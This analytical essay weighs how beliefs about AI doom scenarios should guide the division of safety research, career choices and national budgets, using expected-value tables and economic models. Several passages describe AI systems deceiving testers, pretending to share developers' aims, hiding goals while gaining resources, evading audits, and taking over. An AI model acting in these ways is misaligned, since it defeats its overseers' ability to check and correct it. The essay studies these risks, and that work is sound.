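Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the moderate should value the work more than the optimist should. The optimist could still value it enough to do it. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes a blogger who puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) at 2.6%. He calls himself a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but he still says the world should do a lot more to prevent an AI catastrophe and encourages readers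 to look for jobs in the field.

If doom and survival are equally likely in contested worlds, a p(doom) of 2.6% allows a credence of up to 5.2% in those worlds. At 5.2%, the programme would save about 8 million lives in expectation. A hundred people who donated instead, as in the first section's example, would save 40,000 lives, one two-hundredth as many. On these figures, a one in 4,000 credence in contested worlds would be enough to justify the programme.

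The result depends on the two points that the programme supposedly gains in a contested world. With smaller gains, the three people's choices come apart:

| Gain in a contested world | Moderate expects | Optimist and pessimist expect | Who should prefer the programme to donating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 80 million lives | 8 million lives | All three |
| 0.005 points | 200,000 lives | 20,000 lives | Only the moderate |
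| 0.0005 points | 20,000 lives | 2,000 lives | None of them |

A moderate credence changes the decision only when the gain in a contested world is between 0.001 and 0.01 points. Above that range all three should back the programme, and below it none of them should. The range moves down if the stake also includes future generations, as it does for Hazem, and up if the alternative is better than these donations. Increasing the stake never makes the programme worthwhile for the polarised person, because they multiply it by zero.

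An extreme credence also needs more support than a middling one. *Success without dignity* puts the burden of proof on those who are confident of doom, and suggests that luck could be enough to save humanity unless someone shows otherwise. One could make the same demand of confident optimists. Forethought's discussion of ignorance treats a true risk of one in 10,000 as not much less plausible than a true risk of one half, which is a reason to take extreme risks seriously as possibilities but not to hold an extreme p(doom). A person who spreads credence evenly over both ends of the range still averages out at 50%, so reaching 3.5% or 96.5% requires evidence that favours one end over the other.

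Even a small chance of being wrong can multiply the polarised person's very low estimate of what the work is worth, as with Coral's verdict on the drone project. The same doubt changes the moderate's high estimate much less. If the moderate admits a 5% chance that the polarised person is right, the programme loses only a twentieth of its value.

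## Which scenarios should safety work be aimed at?

The funder in an earlier example had to choose between technical research, which lowered the risk of doom by four percentage points in a contested world, and a campaign to halt AI development, which lowered it by three points in a doomed world. Most funders, and the field as a whole, can pay for some of each, so they also have to decide how to divide their effort.

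### Dividing effort between possible worlds

Projects can be ranked by their average effect across the possible worlds, weighted by the credence in each. With even credence in the two worlds, research lowers the risk by an average of 2 points and the campaign by 1.5. A third project that lowered the risk by 2.2 points in both worlds would rank above them, even though it is not the best choice in either world.

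This ranks projects of a fixed size, but returns usually diminish as a project grows. The funder should therefore keep moving money to wherever the next dollar lowers p(doom) most, and stop when the last dollar achieves the same in every project. (A project whose first dollar achieves less than that gets nothing.)

Suppose the effects of research and the campaign each grow with the square root of their share of the budget. If research gets a share $x$, the campaign gets the rest, and $c$ is the credence in a contested world, the expected fall in p(doom) is

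$$V(x)=4c\sqrt{x}+3(1-c)\sqrt{1-x}$$

The last dollar achieves the same in both projects when

$$\frac{4c}{2\sqrt{x}}=\frac{3(1-c)}{2\sqrt{1-x}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{x}{1-x}=\left(\frac{4c}{3(1-c)}\right)^2$$

| Credence in a contested world | Best share for research | Fall in p(doom) with that split | Fall with everything on the better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.8% | 3.80 points | 3.80 points |
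| 80% | 97% | 3.26 | 3.20 |
| 50% | 64% | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 43% | 50% | 2.42 | 1.71 |
| 20% | 10% | 2.53 | 2.40 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.86 | 2.85 |

In every row, the best budget is split between the two projects, but the shares don't match the credences. Someone who is 80% confident in a contested world does best to spend 97% of the money on research. Splitting the budget helps most when the two projects look about equally good, and even then the exact split isn't critical. At even credence, the best share for research is 64%, but giving it 90% still lowers p(doom) by 2.37 points.

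One person adds too little to change these returns, so individuals don't need to divide their own time in the ideal proportions. They should join whichever project the field has neglected. If the field spends 90% of its effort on research and credence is split evenly, one more person on the campaign achieves 2.25 times as much as one more on research, even though research is the better project overall. Someone choosing a career therefore needs to know what others are working on as well as which world is likely.

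Splitting the budget is a mistake when returns increase with funding. If a campaign achieves nothing until it has a third of the budget, giving it a tenth wastes the money.

### Should work target the worlds where trial and error fails?

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a well-known argument that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should mostly work on the harder worlds, where trial and error is not enough to align it. In most technical fields, he says, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that method is enough to align AI, humanity probably survives, so the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly worlds where the method fails.

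The method could fail because AI suddenly becomes much more capable, so that the first dangerous system has to be right, or because a system behaves well in tests to deceive its testers. Wentworth spends more time on more mundane failures. In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard, and they make the program fail silently. Customers still have the same problems, but the executive no longer sees them. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's ratings of its behaviour, has the same flaw because it removes the faults that raters notice and favours those they overlook.

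People may also not know what to look for. Someone who asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator might never think to ask whether others could turn it into a bomb. Asking the AI for warnings helps only if people can check them. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser says the powder will explode and another says it lets people see distant places, but the lord knows too little chemistry to tell who is right. Some harms also take decades to appear, as they did with leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly in the laboratory.

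Wentworth considers a further problem more fundamental. Trial and error works for goals that people can measure soon afterwards, but much of what people want from AI can't be measured that quickly. In an example Wentworth quotes from the researcher Paul Christiano, trial and error can show which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants.

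Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that trial and error is enough, and puts the risk of doom at 5% if it is and 70% if it isn't. Their p(doom) is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 70% = 31%. Of those 31 percentage points, 28 come from worlds where trial and error fails, which is consistent with Wentworth's argument.

Work on the harder worlds doesn't necessarily achieve more, because the formula counts only the risk that work removes. A project that removed half the risk in the easier worlds would lower p(doom) by 1.5 points. To match it, a project aimed at the harder worlds would have to remove 5.4% of the risk there. Most progress in science and engineering has depended on trial and error, so progress without it could well be more than nine times as hard. Wentworth identifies where the danger lies but doesn't show that anyone can reduce it. However, extra work on the easier worlds may add little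 if AI companies would fix the visible faults anyway.

Even if the first system able to take over the world has to be safe, some trial and error is possible, because researchers can experiment on weaker systems first. They can deliberately build a misaligned model and test which methods detect or repair it, or examine a model's internal workings for problems that its behaviour doesn't reveal. This work could make AI safer in some of the harder scenarios, though nobody knows how well the lessons will apply to far more capable systems.

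The premise that humanity survives if trial and error succeeds is also weak. An aligned system might serve someone who wants to kill or permanently subjugate everyone else. People might also gradually hand over so much of the economy and government to AI that they lose control of their future. If these dangers raise the risk in the easier worlds from 5% to 30%, those worlds' contribution to p(doom) rises from 3 percentage points to 18, compared with 28 from the harder worlds. Better alignment methods would do little to reduce the extra 15 points. That would take laws, security and limits on who controls the systems.

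### Anthropic's three scenarios

A developer can prepare for several scenarios at once rather than concentrate on the hardest ones. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios and the work the company would do in each.

| Scenario | How hard it is to make AI safe | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods, such as RLHF, are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce present-day harms, and perhaps help policymakers with risks such as shifts in international power |
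| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | The problem is essentially unsolvable | Gather evidence of this and sound the alarm, so that institutions can prevent the development of dangerous AI |

These scenarios are close to the easy, contested and doomed worlds, with two differences. In the optimistic scenario, safety failures would not cause a catastrophe, but deliberate misuse still could. In the pessimistic one, technical research cannot prevent catastrophe, but halting AI development might.

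Anthropic called this a portfolio approach. It expected safety research to matter most in intermediate scenarios, but didn't want to plan only for those. It therefore sought both better techniques for making systems safe and better ways to measure how safe they are. Measurement would be useful in all three scenarios, like the project that lowered the risk by 2.2 points in both worlds. It could confirm that a safe system is safe, find faults while there is time to fix them, or convince outsiders that no safety technique works.

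Anthropic's portfolio approach is sensible but vague. Without probabilities for the scenarios or estimates of what each kind of work would achieve, almost any division of effort counts as a portfolio. A company that sells AI also has a financial reason to put too little weight on the scenario in which it should stop. However, Anthropic said that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence against this, and that such a scenario could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed.

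A plan Anthropic published on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025 openly relies on trial and error. Researchers audit a model in several ways during training. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment seems intractable.

How much protection this gives depends on which scenario is true. Suppose good models always pass the audits and misaligned ones pass 10% of the time. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, and the company keeps trying until one passes, the model it accepts has a 9% chance of being misaligned:

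$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5}\approx9\%$$

If 95% of attempts produce a misaligned model, the same audits accept a misaligned one 66% of the time. The company then needs about seven attempts on average, compared with about two in the first case. A long run of failures therefore makes it more likely that the model that finally passes is misaligned, so the procedure needs the instruction to change plans. Wentworth would add that the audits' 10% miss rate may not stay fixed. If researchers train against whatever the audits find, the remaining problems may be ones the audits can't find.

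### Which scenario does the evidence favour?

In late 2025, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He rates the difficulty of alignment on his colleague Chris Olah's scale, which runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to settling whether P equals NP, an unsolved question about which problems computers can solve quickly. Hubinger thinks current models are mostly well aligned, and he expects developers to succeed if they only need to train away faults that people can easily detect. But he sees little evidence against alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme, because the hardest parts have mostly not come up yet.

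One problem is how to supervise systems that are smarter than their supervisors. When Hubinger wrote, people could still read what a model had done and judge it for themselves. Another problem is how to make sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons. Researchers have seen models pretend to share their developers' aims, but the models' written reasoning usually revealed this.

At the start of 2024, Hubinger had estimated the chance that each of three causes of such misalignment would prove catastrophic:

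- **Learning to predict text:** 5–10%. Scaling up this first stage of training might be enough to produce a misaligned model. By late 2025 he had lowered the figure to 1–5%.
- **Misaligned characters:** 10–15%. Later training with rewards might bring out a hostile character that the model had learned to imitate. Developers have met mild versions of this.
- **Long-running tasks:** 20–25%. Training a model to run a company, for example, rewards it for gaining resources and influence, and might produce an agent that hides its real goals. Developers had done little training of this kind, so he considered the threat almost untested.

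The most reassuring evidence thus concerns the threat that worried him least. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If the chance of seeing models as well behaved as today's was 90% if alignment is easy and 80% if it is hard, seeing them raises the probability that it is easy to only 53%. If the chance was 30% if alignment is hard, that probability rises to 75%. Much of the disagreement is about how likely such models would be if alignment were hard.

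A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that the evidence does bear on the difficult parts of alignment. According to the commenter, how developers built today's systems shows that intelligence need not look like ruthless optimisation. The commenter also thinks later training selects too weakly for bad traits to overcome a mostly benign starting point. On this view, good behaviour in current models would have been surprising if alignment were hard.

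Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two researchers who have become much more optimistic. One of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, says he left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can learn from many failures, because progress is smooth and no single new model will be able to overpower everyone. If he is right that current strategies are enough, his decision follows from the allocation rule, since further work of that kind would have almost no marginal value, however much is at stake.

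In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so it is close to the baseline risk that alignment research as a whole could reduce. Even a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion.

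Anthropic's leaders seem to place themselves between these optimists and Wentworth. According to Transformer, Jan Leike, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, says Anthropic can improve its safeguards step by step as its models improve, but that researchers are still working on "easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Chief executive Dario Amodei puts the chance of things going really badly at 25%, which fits an intermediate scenario better than either of the others. Hubinger also remains worried, and his extinction estimate of more than 10%, quoted earlier, dates from September 2026, almost a year after his essay.

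Some people hope to leave the hardest problems to AI systems that can do alignment research. Hubinger supports building such systems but doesn't want people to wait for them. Developers would first have to align those systems, which may require solving some of the same problems. People who had never worked on these problems would also struggle to say what they wanted done or to judge the results, and a race between developers might leave too little time at the end.

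### Weighting a scenario or assuming it

A person can rationally work on a world they consider unlikely if the work would achieve enough there, but it is a mistake to forget that the world is unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about this in "Death with Dignity", a mostly serious essay published on April Fools' Day 2022. He thought humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment, and argued that people facing such odds are tempted to act as if their scheme will work, because everyone will die anyway if it can't. They make another convenient assumption each time they meet an unpleasant fact, and soon they are planning for a world with almost no chance of being real.

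Suppose a scheme depends on three such assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 2.7%. If the scheme lowers the risk of doom by 20 percentage points when they are all true and has no effect otherwise, it lowers the risk by 0.54 points in expectation. A project that lowers the risk by one point whether or not the assumptions are true is better. But someone who takes the assumptions for granted compares 20 points with one and chooses the scheme. They also overlook the harm it could do if any assumption is false. If it raises the risk by one point in that case, it raises p(doom) by about 0.4 points overall.

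Yudkowsky suggested replacing hope with a new measure of progress, the log odds of survival. On this measure, doubling a tiny chance of survival counts about as much as raising a 50% chance to 67%. Using it doesn't change how two projects rank by their effect on the overall chance of survival, because the one that raises the probability more also raises the log odds more.

Calculating the gain in log odds separately for each possible world and then averaging can favor the project that reduces risk less. Suppose survival has a 50% chance in one world and a 0.1% chance in another, with equal credence in each. A project that doubles the odds of survival in the first world adds 8.3 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, while one that triples the odds in the second adds 0.1. The second project still has the larger average gain in log odds, so anyone who used that average to choose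 between them would give up nearly all of the achievable reduction in risk.

Jeffrey Ladish agreed with the aim of raising the odds but disliked the talk of dying. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he borrowed an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one of them might come up, while knowing it probably won't.

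Ladish grants that this could encourage convenient assumptions, so he distinguishes such assumptions from things that must go right for humanity to survive. Any plan that works will probably need several things to go right, and it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely. Suppose survival requires three independent conditions, each with a 30% chance. Raising one of them to 40% raises the chance of survival from 2.7% to 3.6%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. Someone who treated the other two conditions as certain would calculate a gain of 10 percentage points.

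Commenters on Ladish's essay pointed out that, unlike card players, who know which cards are in the deck, people trying to survive advanced AI don't know all the ways they could succeed. A desperate plan to exploit one way might ruin another that nobody had noticed. Ladish replied that he didn't currently know of any way to succeed, and was working on things that one might require. His advice, then, is mostly to look for strategies that could work.

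Official plans can also depend on long chains of conditions. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and says that the whole plan fails if any one of them fails. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the plan would have a 17% chance of working. The essay recommends alternatives at each step. Adding a second, independent way to meet one condition, also with an 80% chance of working, would raise that condition's chance to 96% and the plan's chance to 20%. People who assume that the main plan will work often underestimate how useful it is to work on a backup.

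Holden Karnofsky disagrees that survival needs a miracle. In *Success without dignity*, he gives humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. For example, training on human writing might give AI systems a good grasp of what people want, and simple checks, such as AI "watchdogs" that look for faults in other systems, might work well.

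Those who expect doom without a miracle tend to value only buying time and supporting exceptionally brilliant researchers. Karnofsky thinks that, with some luck, ordinary improvements in research, security, monitoring and public communication could each make the difference to survival. He therefore sees positive marginal value in many projects, which under the allocation rule is a reason to pursue a wide mixture. He also suspects that the other view appeals to people who would rather do intellectual work than deal with politics and public relations. That suspicion is fair, but people who are good at politics are also tempted to favor the view that makes their own skills useful.

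### Political will and timelines

Scenarios also differ in how hard governments and companies will try to reduce the risk from misalignment. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends strongly on this effort, and he grades his plans by the amount of political will available. According to Transformer, he estimates that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

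AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such a future, called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not predict it will happen. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the proposal in July. An earlier draft treaty with a similar aim, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), concedes that the political will did not yet exist.

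Plan C assumes much less. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months and is willing to spend several of them on safety. A takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome. The plan's creators recommend it only as the best use of limited resources, and they expect companies to behave less reasonably than it assumes.

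Campaigns can change political will, so someone choosing between these plans can't treat it as fixed. Suppose there is a 10% chance of enough will for Plan A, which would bring the risk to Greenblatt's 7%, and that the risk is otherwise 50% (an invented figure). Research that lowers the 50% to 49% reduces the overall risk by 0.9 percentage points, since it helps only in the 90% of cases without Plan A. Each percentage point added to the chance of Plan A reduces the overall risk by 0.43 points, a hundredth of the gap between 50% and 7%. A campaign would have to raise that chance by about 2.1 points to match the research. It would be another convenient assumption to prepare only for Plan A because it is the safest future, or to ignore that it can be made more likely.

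The same reasoning applies to timelines, meaning how soon dangerous AI will arrive. A student might start work now on the safety of current models or first spend years training as a researcher. Suppose starting now would lower the risk by 0.002 percentage points if dangerous AI arrives soon and by 0.0005 points if it arrives late, while training first would have no effect if it arrives soon and would lower the risk by 0.0015 points if it arrives late. The two options are equally good if the chance of an early arrival is one in three, and starting now is better if the chance is higher. An early arrival might leave each person with more influence, because fewer people would be working on the problem, but it would also leave less time for the work to succeed. The student should include both effects in the estimates and weight them by the chance of each timeline, rather than assume the timeline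 in which their work would matter most.

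## What do worked estimates for a career or a society conclude?

The student in the last example needed a figure for how much one career would lower the risk of doom. A few people have tried to estimate this, and economists have asked how much of its income a society should spend to lower it.

### One career

Hazem found only one earlier attempt at the career question, a 2022 table by Jordan Taylor called *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions*. Each column gives the career's value under a different set of opinions about AI and the long-term future. Taylor deliberately leaned towards slow timelines to see how far those opinions would have to move before the career stopped looking worthwhile, and found that they had to move a long way. By Taylor's estimates, people should turn the career down only if they think that safety work will be well staffed, that it is very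 unlikely to help, and that humanity will almost certainly die out soon anyway. In all but the two most sceptical columns, the career was worthwhile even for someone who gives no weight to future people.

Taylor gave the field a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where its work plausibly matters, and divided this by the number of people in the field. A forum commenter pointed out that this gives the average contribution, not the marginal one, and proposed spreading the chance over doublings of the total effort. As an illustration, the commenter supposed that each doubling removes 5–10% of the risk. Hazem's calculator takes its most important guess from the lower end of this illustrative range.

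Hazem wanted a floor, an estimate modest enough to persuade sceptical friends. These are the calculator's main inputs:

| Input | Default | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Attributed to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters |
| Working years | 3.6 | Graduation in 2029, with AGI ending the career around 2033 |
| Output in those years | 1.7 average researcher-years | Hazem's assumption that juniors rank in the less productive half, with output figures from tenured Norwegian academics |
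| Total effort by the field | 15,000 researcher-years | Hazem's estimate |
| Risk removed by each doubling of effort | 5% | A forum comment |
| Share that no substitute would have contributed | 30% | A judgement call |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Births in future generations, with discounts for other causes of extinction and for a possible recovery |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | \$4,000 | GiveWell |

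The calculator values the whole career at \$13.6 million. It counts donations at 74% of their face value, because AI might soon end poverty anyway or kill the people the donations saved. To match the career, a donor would have to give \$18.4 million, or about \$5.1 million for each of the 3.6 years.

The listed inputs don't quite lead to that result. If each doubling removes 5% of the risk, a 1% increase in total effort removes about 0.074% of it, so the number of lives saved should be

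$$0.75\%\times0.074\times\frac{1.7}{15{,}000}\times30\%\times90\text{ billion}\approx1{,}700$$

At \$4,000 each, they are worth \$6.8 million, which is half of what Hazem reports. The post doesn't explain the other factor of two.

In May 2026, a member of Samotsvety wrote that the group's actual estimate of the risk, from 2022, was 25%, not 0.75%. This is the more serious of the two sourcing errors Hazem has acknowledged. He doesn't know where the 0.75% came from, and thinks he probably failed to check it when an AI model was helping to find sources. The same reader pointed out that a Samotsvety forecast of AGI from January 2026, which Hazem had cited, doesn't exist. The group's published timeline dates from 2023.

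Almost every input multiplies the result, so it is easy to see how much each one matters. The figures below scale Hazem's \$5.1 million in proportion, changing one input at a time:

| Change | Donations needed to match the career, per year |
|---|---|
| None | \$5.1 million |
| Risk of 0.38%, the superforecasters' median | \$2.6 million |
| Risk of 25%, Samotsvety's actual estimate | \$170 million |
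| Each doubling removes 1% of the risk | \$1 million |
| Each doubling removes 10% of the risk | \$10 million |
| Only 10% of the contribution is irreplaceable | \$1.7 million |
| Only the 8 billion people now alive count | \$450,000 |

(The third row assumes that a doubling removes the same fraction of a large risk as of a small one.) The probability of catastrophe changes the answer most in this table, but surveys and tournaments provide at least some evidence about it, though disputed. There is no such evidence for the effect of a doubling, which could be 0.1% or zero. The Samotsvety member had made a separate estimate that was in the same range as the corrected calculator's. That is reassuring about the calculator's structure, but it can't confirm the effect of a doubling, because nobody has measured it.

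Hazem argues that rejecting the career requires holding many sceptical beliefs at once, such as that the risk is below 0.38%, that a doubling removes less than 3% of it and that almost anyone could take one's place. Holding several of these together seems overconfident to Hazem. But moderate changes to every input can also lower the estimate sharply. Halving the risk, the effect of a doubling, the person's output, the irreplaceable share and the number of people at stake cuts the result 32-fold, to about \$160,000 a year. Doubling all five raises it to about \$160 million. Because these results differ about a thousandfold, \$5 million is a poor lower bound.

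*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a rougher attempt that took a couple of hours, illustrates the same problem. Its low estimate is that one researcher saves 830 years of life, and its middle estimate is 5 million years, about 6,000 times as many. A factor of six comes from different assumptions about how much life there is to save, and a factor of four comes from the number of researchers who share the credit. The remaining factor of 250 comes from guesses about the field's effect, which are a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1% in the low case and a 50% chance of cutting it by 5% in the middle case.

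The post also multiplies these cuts by all the years of life that extinction would destroy, which is right if the cuts are in percentage points or if extinction is otherwise certain. If a 5% cut instead means removing a twentieth of a 10% risk, the middle estimate falls to 500,000 years. In the low case, a year of research saves about one life, slightly less than the post's estimate for giving £3,000 to charity. In the middle case, a donor would have to earn £62.5 million a year to do as much good as the researcher.

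### A society's budget

A society has the same choice on a larger scale. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around \$10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth \$100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. The argument puts no value on future generations, so it doesn't depend on any view about them.

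Jones, an economist at Stanford, then builds a model in which a society can spend part of its income for a period of $T$ years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. If it spends a share $s$ of GDP every year, the risk is

$$\delta(s)=\delta_0\left[(1-\varphi)+\varphi\,(1-\xi)^{sT}\right]$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk if it spends nothing. The removable share, $\varphi$, is the fraction of the risk that unlimited spending would eliminate. Effectiveness, $\xi$, is the fraction of this removable risk that disappears when the society spends an entire year's GDP on it. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, a year's GDP removes half of the removable part, and the period is ten years. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year. Over the decade this comes to 1.58 years' worth of GDP, which leaves $0.5^{1.58}$, or a third, of the removable risk. The total risk falls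 from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones then varies the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| A fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Four-fifths of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
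| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget roughly doubles when the effectiveness of spending rises from 20% to 50%, but it shrinks again at 80% because a smaller sum already removes most of the risk.

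Sometimes the best budget is nothing. Let $v$ be the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of income. Jones starts from 180 and lowers this to about 120, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and because he discounts the future by 1% a year. The first dollar isn't worth spending if, approximately,

$$\xi\,T\times\varphi\,\delta_0\,v<1$$

In the baseline, $\varphi\delta_0v$ is 0.6 and $\xi T$ is 5, so the product is 3 and some spending is worthwhile. If effectiveness or the removable share were a fifth of its baseline value, the product would be 0.6 and the society should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the risk is only 0.1%.

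If unlimited spending would make contested worlds safe, the removable share $\varphi$ is the fraction of p(doom) that comes from those worlds. The optimist's p(doom) of 3.5% consists of one point from doomed worlds and 2.5 from contested ones, so $\varphi$ is 2.5/3.5, or 71%. The pessimist's 96.5% also includes 2.5 points from contested worlds, so $\varphi$ is about 2.6%. The best budget in the model depends only on the product $\varphi\delta_0$, which is 2.5 points for both, so they should spend the same amount. The product is 25 points for the moderate and zero for the polarised person.

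### Averaging budgets or choosing one

Nobody knows these parameters, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations that draw them at random. Each simulation draws the risk uniformly from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and effectiveness from 0% to 99%. The value of a life and the length of the period also vary.

| | Average best budget | Draws in which nothing is best | Draws in which at least 1% of GDP is best |
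|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from 0% to 2% | 8.1% of GDP | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| The same, counting one future generation | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk from 0% to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Jones concludes that large budgets are justified in most cases. But each of the 10 million draws gives the best budget for a society that knows its own parameters. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing them, and the average of those 10 million budgets isn't the best choice for it.

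To see why, suppose the removable risk is equally likely to be 1% or zero, with everything else as in the baseline. A society that knew it was 1% should spend 23.2% of GDP, and one that knew it was zero should spend nothing, so the average of the two budgets is 11.6%. A society that doesn't know should act on the expected benefit, which is the same as if the removable risk were certain to be 0.5%. That is Jones's baseline, where the best budget is 15.8%.

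The average can also be too high. If there is a one in ten chance that the removable risk is 1%, the average of the best budgets is 2.3% of GDP, but the expected removable risk is 0.1%, too low to justify any spending in the model. For the same reason, a government that could first learn everything would choose to spend nothing in 33.1% of draws, but this doesn't mean there is a one-third chance that it should spend nothing.

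### Ten years of costs

A more serious problem with the size of these budgets is that the model in the March 2025 version of the paper seems to compare the benefit of a whole period's spending with the cost of a single year. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of income and lowers their risk of death by a third of a percentage point. With a life valued at 120 years of income, that reduction is worth only 0.4 years of income, so the society would pay about four times what the protection is worth to it.

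The mismatch seems to come from the units. Jones measures spending as a share of the whole period's income but enters the value of life in years of income. If the model includes the cost for all ten years, the factor $T$ drops out of the condition for spending nothing, and the baseline society should spend nothing. Its first dollars would save lives at a cost of about \$16 million each, more than the \$10 million at which Jones values them.

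With this correction, Jones's 15.8% becomes the right budget for a risk of 10% instead of 1%. The optimist and the pessimist should each spend 8.3% of GDP, and the moderate about 33%. By a rough calculation, the best budget would be zero in more than three-quarters of the main simulation's draws, compared with a third as published. The model still supports a large budget for people whose p(doom) is as high as many surveyed researchers', but no longer for a risk of 1%.

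The corrected result also depends heavily on how Jones models the effect of spending. In his formula, the first 1% of a year's GDP removes almost exactly as much risk as the second, and neither removes much. Under Hazem's assumption about doublings, the first 1% removes much more than the second. The two models differ less on the effect of spending a full year's American GDP, about \$29 trillion. If a researcher-year costs \$200,000, the field's 15,000 researcher-years cost \$3 billion, so spending \$29 trillion would double the total effort 13 times and remove about half of the risk. This is not far from Jones's baseline, in which half of the risk is removable and the same sum removes half of that, or a quarter of the total.

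The two assumptions give very different results for smaller sums. One per cent of that GDP, or \$290 billion, would pay for between six and seven doublings of effort and remove 29% of the risk on Hazem's assumption. On Jones's it would remove 0.35%, about an eightieth as much. With Hazem's 5% per doubling, a baseline risk of 1% and all ten years of costs counted, the best budget is about 0.6% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.63%. A society that spends almost nothing on safety can therefore have good reason to spend far more, even at a low p(doom). This conclusion depends heavily on early doublings working as well as Hazem supposes, and neither Hazem's guess nor Jones's is based on data.

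### How much risk is worth taking?

Jones takes it for granted that somebody will build the dangerous AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether anyone should. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and describe two routes by which it leads to doom. In both, it takes over the important decisions. It may be misaligned from the start, or it may start out aligned and then fail to correct its goals when circumstances change. If $p_1$ is the chance that such AI arrives, $p_2$ that it takes over, $p_3$ that it is misaligned and $p_4$ that an aligned one can't correct itself, then

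$$p(\text{doom})=p_1p_2p_3+p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

Someone who answers 50% to all four questions gets 19%. Someone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive, but puts the chance of a takeover at 30%, of misalignment at 30% and of later failure at 50%, gets about the same result. They expect quite different futures, because the first person thinks there is an even chance that transformative AI never comes.

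Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two futures. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year for ever and AI poses no risk of extinction. With one, everybody dies at once if the AI is misaligned, and otherwise consumption grows by 30% a year. The planner discounts the future by 3% a year. If $W_0$ is the welfare of the first future and $W_A$ that of the second when all goes well, the highest acceptable risk is

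$$p^*=1-\frac{W_0}{W_A}$$

In the main case, the highest probability of extinction the planner accepts is 0.28%, far below almost every published p(doom). The planner accepts certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. These two results are equivalent, because at a discount rate of 3%, everything after year 196 carries 0.28% of the total weight.

The figure depends on how much people gain from becoming richer. The planner uses the function

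$$u(C)=\frac{C^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}$$

where $\theta$ measures aversion to risk and $C$ is consumption in multiples of the minimum on which a person can survive. The main case has a $\theta$ of 1.5, at which utility can never exceed 2, however rich people become. When $\theta$ is 1 or less, there is no limit.

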